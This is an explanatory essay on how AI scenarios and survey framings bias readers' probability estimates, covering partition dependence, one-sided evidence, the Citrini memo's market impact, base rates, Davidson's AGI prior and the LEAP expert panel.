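How somebody divides up the possibilities can also influence the probabilities they give. If a person knows nothing about K possibilities, and only one can happen, it seems natural to give each a probability of 1/K. Psychologists call this the ignorance prior. People who do know something about the possibilities often stay too close to this prior, so their answers depend on how many possibilities they see, an effect called partition dependence.

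*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, illustrates partition priming with the question of whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Given the same weather, someone who sees two possibilities, hottest or not, starts at a probability of 1/2, while someone who compares Sunday with each of the other six days starts at 1/7, or about 14 percent.

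In the Stanford experiment, the doctors' average estimates for gastroenteritis were close to the ignorance prior, which splits probability evenly among the entries on the list. They gave it 31 percent on the three-entry list and 16 percent on the six-entry list, compared with 33 and 17 for an even split. But they didn't divide everything evenly, since they gave "none of the above" 50 percent on the short list instead of 33. Both their medical knowledge and the length of the list evidently affected their estimates.

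For AI scenarios, the effect could be large. Six of CFG's ten endings have fast progress, two have steady progress and two have slow progress. A reader who starts by treating the ten endings as equally likely gives fast progress a 60 percent chance. If she starts by treating slow, steady and fast progress as equally likely, she gives it 33 percent. CFG divided fast progress into more endings because it raises more questions for governments, which is no reason to think fast progress is more likely. A fixed list of options in a survey, such as LEAP's three scenarios of progress, could influence respondents in the same way.

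People's probability estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided up, even when they give a range instead of a single figure. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found this effect in both their lower and upper estimates, although they could have used a wide range to admit that they didn't know how to divide up the possibilities.

### Hearing one side of a case

In these experiments, people may not have realised that anything was missing. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, ruled out that explanation. They gave 137 students at San Jose State University short accounts of six lawsuits based on real ones. In one, a union representative insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor of a drugstore, as he had done for three years, and the manager had him arrested for trespassing. The representative sued for false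 arrest. The store argued that its contract with the union let it confine such talks to breaks, away from the shop floor.

Some students read the background and both sides' arguments, then voted for one side. Others read only the background, or the background and one side's arguments, and predicted how many of 20 students who had read both sides voted for the plaintiff. The researchers repeatedly told the predictors that the voters had read more than they had. The arguments also contained no new facts, so the predictors could have guessed much of what they hadn't read.

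Students who had read only the plaintiff's side predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who had read only the defendant's side predicted 9.5. They also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the right number. Their ranges were slightly narrower than those of students who had read both sides (10.4 votes compared with 11.1), although they should have been wider, because people with half the arguments have more to be uncertain about. People seem to take the consistency of a one-sided account as a sign that they can predict well.

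As the students worked through the cases, those with partial information grew more confident and gave narrower ranges, while those with both sides gave wider ones. Somebody who reads several scenarios from the same point of view may likewise grow more confident without learning anything about any other.

One-sided reading did not always make predictions less accurate. Students who had read only the plaintiff's side missed the true vote by 22 percentage points on average, but those who had read only the defendant's side missed by 18, the same as those who had read both. Even students who had read both sides overestimated the plaintiff's support, so a push towards the defendant happened to help. One-sided evidence can bring a reader closer to the truth if her other errors point the opposite way, but she can't know beforehand that they do.

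The bias was largest when both sides had strong arguments and small when the voters nearly all agreed. Six cases are too few to measure this pattern well, but it makes sense because leaving out a weak argument does little harm. So the harm from reading only about fast AI progress depends on how strong the case for slower progress is.

In another experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors arguing two of the cases for nearly four minutes a side. Students who saw the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes for the plaintiff, and those who saw the defendant's lawyer predicted 7.7. The gap of 4.9 votes is much wider than the 2.8 in the first experiment, but part of the increase comes from the choice of cases. When presented on paper, the same two cases had produced a gap of about 3.6 votes at the same university, and they later produced a gap of 7.1 at Stanford. The experiments therefore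 don't show that longer, more vivid arguments make the bias worse.

The Stanford experiment also tested a remedy. Before predicting the vote, half of the 149 students rated how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be compared with the ones they had read, on a five-point scale from "much weaker" to "much stronger". In this group the gap was 2.7 votes instead of 7.1. On average they expected the missing arguments to be almost as strong, so the other students had probably not thought about those arguments, rather than judged them weak. When Brenner and colleagues asked this group, 60 percent also said they would be more confident after seeing both sides.

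A reader who finishes *AI 2027* can likewise ask whether the best case for slower progress would be weaker or stronger than the one she just read. Asking takes less time than finding that case, but it's a poor substitute for reading it. Brenner and colleagues reported that the question brought the two groups closer together, but they didn't report whether it made the predictions more accurate. If the missing case is weak, a reader who assumes it's about as strong will adjust too far.

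### Advertised funds, hidden numbers and repeated reports

Investment companies tend to advertise their better-performing funds. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Jonathan Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that the median performance rank of advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentile. Good results may still be evidence of skill, but luck alone can produce results good enough to advertise. If a company runs 20 funds whose results are independent and depend entirely on chance, the probability that at least one lands in the top tenth is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent.

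Koehler and Mercer ran experiments with advertisements of this kind. Both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised results as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In another experiment, with a large, well-known company, reminding people of the wider set that the results came from corrected the error, though their skill in statistical reasoning also mattered. Koehler and Mercer concluded that people understand selection well enough but tend not to think about the wider set. When an article introduces a scenario's author by his most successful past prediction, it is also worth asking how many predictions he made and how many other people were making them.

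The economist Benjamin Enke studied the error in a more abstract setting in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020). Participants estimated an average from a few random numbers, knowing that a rule could hide numbers that disagreed with their first guess. Many averaged only the numbers they could see. A substantial share of them didn't seem to think of the hidden numbers at all. People made the mistake less often when the problem was simpler.

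A dice game shows how to correct for hidden evidence. A friend rolls ten dice under ten cups, then lifts every cup that hides a four, five or six. You see one of each, for an average of 5. The seven dice still covered must each show a one, two or three, so they should average about 2, and the best estimate for all ten is (15 + 14) ÷ 10, or 2.9. You can make this correction only because you know how many dice are hidden and why. Nobody knows how many AI scenarios went unwritten, and the reasons are partly a guess, but a reader can still work out which direction the correction should go.

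In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied how people combine overlapping reports. Participants saw one original number and several reports, each of which averaged that number with a new one. If the original is 100 and three reports each give 70, the plain average of the four figures is 77.5. But the new number behind each report must be 40, so the true average of the underlying numbers is (100 + 40 + 40 + 40) ÷ 4, or 55. Many participants didn't separate out the new numbers, and so counted the shared one several times. Most of them could do the arithmetic, and drawing their attention to the separate numbers behind the reports greatly reduced the error.

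Scenarios that borrow the same forecast of computing power overlap like this, except that readers can rarely recover the separate inputs with a subtraction.

### Whether reading more scenarios helps

A reader who knows only fast scenarios should read a slow one, but reading more scenarios can also make too many futures seem likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts considered possible futures for places they knew well. As he had them spell out more futures, they judged more of them likely, until the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 percent. Experts who were open to many points of view were more prone to this than experts who held firmly to one big idea. They could imagine how each future might happen, and they raised its probability without lowering the others.

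Paul Schoemaker, who studies business strategy, reported in 1993 that people who worked through several scenarios tended to give wider confidence ranges for uncertain quantities. This can be an improvement, since people's ranges are often too narrow.

The two results are consistent because each man asked for a different kind of estimate. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that AI systems will begin doing most AI research between 2028 and 2034. A convincing story about a long stall may lead her to extend the range to 2045, which is sensible and doesn't require her to adjust any other estimate. If she has to put a probability on a stall instead, the same story may raise it from 10 percent to 25. Those 15 points have to come from other futures, but the story doesn't indicate which ones, so she may leave the rest of her estimates alone. If she does this with five such stories, her probabilities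 will add up to more than 100 percent.

The stories also have to differ in how fast AI progresses. The students in Brenner's study gave narrower ranges when they had heard only one side, so ten stories about rapid progress could make a reader more certain of the date, even if each describes a different government or disaster.

### Making the branches add up to 100 percent

A reader can correct inflated totals by putting every branch on one list without overlaps, adding an entry for "anything else", and making the probabilities add up to 100 percent. But the doctors at Stanford followed this rule and still gave too little probability to "none of the above". Redelmeier and colleagues suggest unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. So a reader should spell out what "anything else" contains before settling on any number.

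Suppose a reader wants to know how AI will progress through 2030. She has read scenarios about four possibilities and writes down how likely each one seems. All the figures are invented.

| AI progress to the end of 2030 | First estimate | With "anything else" spelled out | Scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up, mainly because AI systems take over AI research | 45% | 45% | 30% |
| Continues at about today's pace | 40% | 40% | 27% |
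| Slows, mainly because researchers run short of ideas, data or power | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Slows, mainly because governments restrict it | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| Anything else | 5% | 18% | 12% |
| Total | 135% | 148% | 100% |

Her first estimates add up to 135 percent. If she divided each by 1.35, "anything else" would get less than 4 percent, so she first asks what it could contain. Investors might lose patience and withdraw their money (6 percent), a war might cut off the supply of chips (4 percent), or people might find a much better method without AI's help (3 percent). She adds 5 percent for things she can't name. That makes 18 percent for "anything else" and raises the total to 148. Dividing everything by 1.48 gives the last column. The chance that AI takes over research and speeds it up falls from 45 percent to 30, and "anything else" gets 12 percent.

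Scaling every entry by the same factor assumes that all were equally inflated, which is unlikely if she has read ten stories about automated research and none about investors withdrawing their money. She might move a few more points to the branches she has read least about. But if she had good evidence for the 45 percent, such as measurements of how much research AI systems already do, she should keep that figure and cut the others until the total is right.

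She can check whether the way she divided the list influenced her by answering a yes-or-no question: will AI systems take over AI research and speed it up by the end of 2030? If she says 45 percent here and 30 percent on the list, the wording accounts for the 15-point difference, and she shouldn't treat either number as precise. When she later divides a branch into smaller ones, say by year or by which country leads, their probabilities should add up to that branch's 30 percent, even if there are three detailed stories about automated research.

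## A scenario that moved markets in February 2026

Most people in these experiments had little to lose by being wrong, but in February 2026 an AI scenario reached investors with money at stake. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known by its headline *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, appeared on Sunday 22 February. It is written as a financial memo dated 30 June 2028 that looks back on two years of economic decline. James van Geelen, who founded the investment research firm Citrini in 2023, published it with Alap Shah, a technology investor who had suggested the idea. They wrote in the preface that it was a scenario, not a prediction, and that they wanted to explore the neglected possibility that AI could work as well as its supporters hope and still wreck the economy.

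### From cheap software to a crash

In the scenario, by late 2025 a competent programmer using coding agents can copy an ordinary business software product in weeks. Customers use this threat to bargain for discounts. Software companies lose revenue, lay off staff and spend the savings on AI, and other companies with many office workers do the same. The people who lose their jobs spend less, or take lower-paid work and push down wages in those jobs. Companies that sell to consumers then cut costs with still more AI, and the cycle repeats. Meanwhile, shoppers' own AI agents find the cheapest delivery, insurance and means of payment, which ruins businesses that depend on fees.

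The top 10 percent of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so Van Geelen and Shah reckon that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. In their scenario, the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. Software companies default on their loans, the losses reach life insurers that hold those loans, and markets crash in November. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent, the S&P 500 (an index of 500 large American companies) is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak, and homeowners with excellent credit are starting to miss mortgage payments.

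### What happened on 23 February

The memo had about 10 million views on X within days, according to McLean's *Will AI Doom Us All?* (2026). Share prices fell when American markets opened on the Monday. The index figures below come from Kanchwala's *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral* (2026). The figures for the software fund come from Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?*, and those for the companies come from a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *Yapay Zeka'nın geleceği raporu, finans devlerinin hisselerini vurdu*.

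| Index, fund or company | Fall on 23 February | Among the companies named in the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 1.7% (822 points) | |
| S&P 500 | 1% | |
| Nasdaq | 1.1% | |
| A fund of software shares | 4.8% | |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes |
| Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler | More than 9% each | No |
| IBM | 13%, its worst day since 2000 | No |

American Express, Mastercard, Blackstone and KKR, which the memo names, also fell. But some of the steepest falls were at companies it doesn't mention. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, wrote that many stocks named in the memo had tanked, then immediately mentioned Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler. That sequence makes the memo look more powerful than it was.

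A Literary Hub headline put the total loss at $200 billion, PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk* at $300 billion, and McLean at $700 billion, almost all of it in the first hour of trading. None of the three sources shows a calculation. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth very roughly $60 trillion, so a 1 percent fall would be about $600 billion. The largest estimate may therefore cover the whole market and the smaller ones only the sectors that fell most, though this is a guess.

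### Whether the memo caused the fall

Investors had other reasons to sell, several of which the economist Paul Krugman listed in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. The Supreme Court had just ruled most of President Trump's signature tariffs illegal, Trump had responded with steep new ones, the European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the United States, and people feared an American attack on Iran. The memo and the new tariffs both came out over the weekend, so a sharp fall in the first hour on Monday fits either explanation.

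A drop of 1 percent is also fairly ordinary. Slashdot's *Which Piece of Speculative Fiction Had the Greatest Single-Day Stock Market Impact?* (2026) relays a tongue-in-cheek comparison from the *Financial Times* blog Alphaville. The S&P 500 fell 1.04 percent on the Monday after the memo, its worst day in nearly two weeks, and 1.11 percent on the day *The Matrix* opened in American cinemas.

IBM's fall probably had a different cause. Anthropic had been promoting AI agents that modernise old computer systems, including programs in COBOL, a decades-old language that many banks still depend on. IBM earns money from such systems. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) ran an event study of this news, comparing share prices around the date with what their usual relation to a benchmark would predict. From 23 to 25 February, eight companies that service old systems, including IBM, lost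 an average of 6.4 percent relative to a benchmark of seven software and infrastructure companies.

This study can't separate the effect of Anthropic's news from that of the memo. Gong also found a relative loss of 2.6 percent among 16 financial companies, but these include American Express and Capital One, which both do badly in the memo. The benchmark includes ServiceNow, which also does badly there. Gong describes the exercise as exploratory, and there doesn't seem to be an event study of the memo itself. Such a study would need to compare the companies the memo names with similar ones it leaves out.

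The best evidence that the memo mattered is the mix of companies whose shares fell. McLean points out that Mastercard, DoorDash and Blackstone seemed to have nothing in common except that the memo mentioned them, and all three fell much further than the market. Tariffs don't obviously explain why investors sold shares in a food delivery company. So the memo probably contributed to these falls, but nobody knows how much of the whole market's 1 percent fall it caused.

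Van Geelen told Bloomberg that the market was already jumpy and that the memo gave worried investors something to focus on. The software fund had lost about 35 percent since September, which fits his account. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* also argues that investors had bet so heavily on AI going well that even a hypothetical risk made some of them sell.

### What share prices reveal about readers

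The 1 percent fall in share prices doesn't show that people treated the scenario as fact despite its label, as Fortune (2026) worried they would. Suppose the memo caused the whole fall, and investors cared only about the chance that the market would end up 38 percent lower. They would have needed to raise that chance by only 2.6 percentage points, since 0.026 × 38 percent is about 1 percent. An investor who learned of a risk she had overlooked could reasonably raise her estimate by that much. Other traders may have thought the memo was nonsense and sold because they expected everyone else to.

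The episode shows that a scenario with no new facts can influence expensive decisions, at least when readers are already nervous. It doesn't show whether the storytelling was responsible, because no comparison group of traders read the same argument as a dry report. It is also a single case, and people remember it because the market fell. As with advertised funds, a reader would need to know how many other viral AI essays were followed by no unusual market movement.

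### The premises of the memo

Written as a conditional claim, the memo has at least six premises:

1. AI agents can do most of the work of many office workers at a small fraction of the cost.
2. Companies replace people with these agents within about two years.
3. Most people who lose their jobs can't find work that pays nearly as well.
4. The money companies save doesn't return to the economy quickly enough as lower prices, investment or spending by their owners.
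5. Governments and central banks don't make up for the lost spending in time.
6. Losses spread through private loans, insurers and mortgages until they cause a financial crisis.

Each premise could turn out differently. Van Geelen and Shah mention two alternatives, new work and government help, but neither prevents the crisis in their story. AI creates some jobs, such as prompt engineers and technicians, but eliminates dozens for each one it creates, a ratio for which they give no source. The government considers taxing AI computing to help pay for transfers to displaced workers, but politicians are still arguing about it in June 2028, and Van Geelen and Shah leave open whether help will come before the mortgage market cracks. PYMNTS objects that unemployment above 10 percent has historically prompted governments to spend or central banks to ease. Van Geelen and Shah also note that the American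 government freely ran deficits of 15 percent during the pandemic, so they needed a better reason why Congress would be slower this time.

The memo hardly considers slow adoption. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, made this a main point of its rebuttal, according to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). Its analyst Frank Flight argued that new technologies usually spread slowly at first, and that replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power than companies use now. He said this demand would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. In the memo, an agent costing $200 a month does the work of a product manager who earned $180,000 a year, or $15,000 a month, so the agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before the manager was cheaper. His argument about price therefore works only if the memo's price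 is far too low or the agent can't do the whole job. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend*, a reply to the memo, takes the second view. An agent that sometimes completes a well-specified test task may still be too unreliable for messy work that depends on knowing the company.

Flight also noted that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier. This is good evidence that the collapse had not begun, but in the memo, postings fall sharply only in November and December 2026.

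### Where the money goes

Economists objected most to the fourth premise. Krugman argued that if AI makes companies much more productive, prices fall and everyone who still has a job can buy more. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a recession. The blogger Noah Smith, whom PYMNTS quotes, called the memo a "scary bedtime story" with no clear model of how income, spending and policy would interact.

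One of the memo's examples helps show what the dispute is about. A company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its workers lose $30 million. Its AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the company has another $15 million to keep as profit or pass on in lower prices. Suppose, with invented percentages, that the workers used to spend 90 percent of that $30 million, or $27 million. If the people who gain the money spend or invest only 60 percent of it, or $18 million, total spending falls by $9 million. If they also spend or invest 90 percent, total spending doesn't fall.

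Citadel overstated its case when it claimed that the scenario requires labour income to collapse completely and the owners of capital to spend nothing. In this example, spending falls even though the owners spend most of their gains. But the memo doesn't account for a lot of the spending in its own story. Technology companies invest $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter in data centres, and that money pays builders and chipmakers. Consumers pay less for deliveries, insurance and estate agents, and nobody in the story seems to spend the savings.

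Krugman allowed one exception, which was that AI could cause a recession if the people and companies that lose from it were deep in debt and had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but it is close to the memo's sixth premise, which van Geelen and Shah support with detail about mortgages and loans to software companies. A reader deciding between Krugman and the memo would learn more from figures on those debts than from another argument about whether technology destroys jobs.

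Workers could also do badly for a long time without a crash. Lichtenberg describes a debate about the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. This history makes the third premise more believable, but it doesn't support the ending, because the British economy kept growing.

Two other critics doubted the memo's starting assumptions. According to a summary by the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that AI as capable as the memo describes would amount to superintelligence and make economic analysis irrelevant. In the memo, AI is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2028, yet people still worry about house prices and the next presidential election. The economist Marco Annunziata thought investors really feared the opposite, that AI would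 pay off too slowly to justify its cost.

Van Geelen and Shah publicly defended the scenario as a possibility. PYMNTS quotes them as saying that they couldn't get comfortable with putting the chance of something like it at zero. That is a very weak claim, consistent with a chance of 1 percent or 30 percent. Shah said the aim was to prevent such a crisis and called for a tax on windfall gains from AI.

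Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reported that Shah sketched a scenario in which 5 percent of white-collar workers could lose their jobs within 18 months. Financial Express reported the same figure as a prediction. Even as a prediction, it is much milder than the memo's scenario. By the memo's count, white-collar workers hold about half of American jobs, so 5 percent of them is about 2.5 percent of all workers. If none of those who lost their jobs found other work, unemployment would rise from a little over 4 percent to nearly 7 percent.

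### The memo against later figures

In June 2026 American unemployment was 4.2 percent, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). To reach 10.2 percent by June 2028, it would have to rise by an average of a quarter of a percentage point a month. Harrison and Cooper (2026), in *U.S. Employment Insight*, judged the labour market solid over the first half of the year, especially compared with what people had feared.

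The details were less reassuring. Employers added only 57,000 jobs in June, and Gould (2026) noted in *USMNT team soars, job growth does not* that analysts attributed about 40,000 of them to the football World Cup. Unemployment fell because 720,000 people left the labour force, while the number of people with jobs fell by 507,000. KPMG added that unemployment among new graduates had risen. None of this shows that AI was the cause, and one month's figures are noisy. Four weeks earlier, Axios (2026) had read the previous jobs report as a sign that hiring was picking up again.

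The American stock market nearly fell into a correction during a war with Iran, then recovered to record highs after a ceasefire in April, according to Citrini's 14 June outlook, *Macro Memo* (Citrini, 2026). The firm expected American shares to keep rising, with larger swings along the way.

The calm figures in June are little evidence against the memo, because its story also has shares rising until October 2026 and no jump in the unemployment rate that year. Such figures were likely whether or not the scenario is coming true, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The memo's later checkpoints are more useful: American job openings fall below 5.5 million in the October 2026 report, advertised jobs in software, finance and consulting drop sharply in the last two months of the year, and new claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027. If office jobs are still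 plentiful at the start of 2027, the second premise will look much weaker, at least on the memo's timetable. A slump in openings would count in its favour, but less than it might seem, because high interest rates or expensive oil could also cause one.

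## Base rates and expert panels as starting points

A reader can form a first estimate of how likely a scenario is from base rates, meaning how often events of that kind have happened in comparable past cases, and from panels of experts who have put numbers on the same question. An honest estimate is harder to make after reading the scenario, because the story makes one future easier to picture than the rest. Investors who read the Citrini memo on the Sunday had until Monday morning to decide how likely a crash was. Anyone who had already written down a figure could have asked how much the memo should change it.

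### Three records and their different answers

Statisticians call the group of past cases behind a base rate its reference class, and most questions about AI fit several. One such question is whether, by the end of 2040, the world economy will start growing several times faster than it does today.

One reference class is the adoption of earlier technologies. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that owners had to redesign factories built around a single steam engine before electricity paid off. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after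 their invention, though newer ones spread faster. If AI takes as long as electricity did, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the big gains will come in the 2060s. On this record, the chance of a jump in growth by 2040 is perhaps 2 percent.

A second reference class is past accelerations in growth. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years or so once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. About 12,000 years passed between the start of farming and the start of industry. One jump in 12,000 years gives about a 0.1 percent chance of another in the next 14 years. Counting in doublings instead gives a chance of about 7 percent, some 60 times as high, because the farming economy doubled only about 13 times in that period and the world economy, at today's pace, will double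 almost once by 2040. The data don't show whether years or doublings are the right unit, and estimates of output in ancient times are very rough. The modern record also gives less reason to expect another jump, since American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for some 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

The third class is past predictions of human-level AI. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) analysed 95 dated predictions and found that over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts and amateurs gave similar answers. On a simple count, every prediction whose date has passed was wrong, but that is true of any invention until someone builds it. The failures also aren't independent pieces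 of evidence, because they all rest on the fact that nobody had built such a machine yet.

### Davidson's prior

In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked out how much weight to give a long run of failure when forecasting AGI. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who knows that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success but knows nothing about how close they are.

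Davidson treated each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. The standard tool for this is a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures. With no failures yet, the chance is one half, so the rule would have given the researchers of 1956 an even chance of building AGI in their first year. Davidson replaced the 2 with 1/f, where f is the chance that a sensible observer would have given that first year:

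chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (1/f + n)

chance of success within m years = m ÷ (1/f + n + m − 1)

He settled on 1/300 as his main value for f after comparing AGI with things like ambitious technologies that scientists were seriously trying to build and mathematical conjectures that took decades to prove. By 2020, researchers had failed for 64 years, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 15), or about 4 percent. An f of 1/1,000 gives 1.5 percent, and an f of 1/100 gives 9 percent.

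As with economic growth, the estimate depends on how time is measured. If research effort grows by 10 percent a year, it doubles about every seven years, and the next seven years will contain roughly as much research as all the years before them. Counting attempts by research effort instead of calendar years therefore raises the estimate. After trying such variants, Davidson arrived at a central estimate of about 8 percent for the probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

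If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, n is 70, and the simple version gives a chance of 14 ÷ 383, or just under 4 percent, that it will arrive by the end of 2040. The six extra years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The formula doesn't include what AI systems learned to do in those years. Davidson left such evidence out on purpose, so that readers could see what the length of the search alone implies and then adjust for what they know about progress.

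### Whether AI belongs to the class of ordinary technologies

The best-known case for using adoption times is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean minor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and the slower step of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect this last step to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars, for example, improved through years of driving on real roads, because rare failures don't show up any other way.

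In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project replied that people have taken up chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to reorganise, and that AI able to do research would be unlike anything in the historical record. AI that automates AI research would improve itself, which no dynamo could do. It could also do much of the kind of redesign work that delayed the electrification of factories.

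Computer design is a partial precedent. Engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades, and chips improved quickly but at a fairly steady rate. People still did the hardest part of the work, so such precedents are weak evidence of what would happen if they no longer did. The lack of a full precedent removes one reason for thinking an explosion of progress unlikely, but it doesn't make one likely.

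The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. In a joint article later in 2025, they agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be one if it were built and deployed soon. Their disagreement is largely about whether that will happen. A reader who thinks AI won't take over research by 2040 has good reason to rely on the record of earlier technologies, but anyone who expects it to do so needs another way to estimate what follows.

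### Using several classes at once

A good rule is to split the question into premises, match each reference class to the premise it is relevant to, and choose the classes before working out what they imply. This helps avoid picking whichever class supports the answer one already favours. If several classes fit the same premise, the reader can average their answers, giving more weight to the cases that most resemble AI in the respect that matters. If no class fits, the reader can estimate that premise directly and try a high and a low figure.

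The question about growth by 2040 has two paths, one in which AI takes over research by then and one in which it doesn't, and their chances add up as in the licensing example. Davidson's formula gives about a 4 percent chance that AI takes over research, and it applies here because AGI could do research. Adoption times and past accelerations apply to the other path, and weighting their figures of 2 and 7 percent equally gives 4.5 percent. No past class covers growth after AI takes over research, so suppose the reader puts that chance at 40 percent, based only on her own judgement. The total is then 0.04 × 40 + 0.96 × 4.5, or about 6 percent.

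If she thinks progress since 2021 justifies a 20 percent chance that AI takes over research, the total doubles to about 12 percent. Sceptics and believers differ mostly over how soon AI will be able to do research and what happens then. History hardly constrains either number, but expert panels have estimated both.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test forecasts, began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Narayanan and Philip Tetlock, describes the first three surveys. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

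Most of the questions are about outcomes that can be measured later. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. But the best-known result comes from a question about three scenarios for AI's abilities at the end of 2030. In "slow progress", AI is a useful assistant that writes competent literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems. In "rapid progress", it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. "Moderate progress" lies in between. The experts' answers averaged 23 percent for rapid and 28 percent for slow, which leaves 49 percent for moderate.

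Murphy and colleagues compared the 23 percent with the predictions of AI company leaders, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, so having too many economists on the panel wouldn't explain the gap. Individual experts did disagree a great deal. Differences between them accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own stated uncertainty accounted for the other half. The 23 percent average therefore doesn't mean that most experts thought the chance was close to that figure.

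### The dispute over the scenario question

In November 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that the survey's slowest scenario was already ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it makes songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Household robots load dishwashers in some homes, although forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect robots of roughly that kind until 2032. Panelists couldn't choose a future in which AI stalls, and the post's author worried that this would push their answers towards faster progress, an effect similar to partition dependence.

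One of the report's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that the institute had asked which scenario matched best, so "slow" included anything slower and "rapid" anything faster. The author added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true, and that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer. Other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes. This is a reasonable defence of the question, but it limits what a reader can learn from the 28 percent, because that figure combines a stall like CFG's "Plateau" with steady improvement and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

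The slow scenario also looks less ambitious now that AI models complete METR's 12-hour software tasks about half the time. This makes a reader in late 2026 wonder how many panelists would still give it 28 percent, although it doesn't show that the whole scenario, including the part about robots, has come true.

Another objection was that the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose two panelists both answer 23 percent for "rapid". One thinks there is a 23 percent chance that AI will advance so far that everybody picks "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The other is certain that AI will end up somewhere in the middle and that 23 percent of her colleagues will call it rapid. Their answers would be reported as the same probability, even though the second panelist gives rapid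 progress almost no chance. And if the first had thought the question asked for the most likely result, he would have answered zero.

The report's author at first defended the practice. Researchers sometimes ask people to predict a future consensus so that they can reward accuracy on questions that have no objective measure. But by 2 December the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also changed its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*. The correction was right. A reader can still use 23 percent as a rough sign of how seriously the panel takes rapid progress, but shouldn't treat it as the probability of the rapid scenario when multiplying probabilities.

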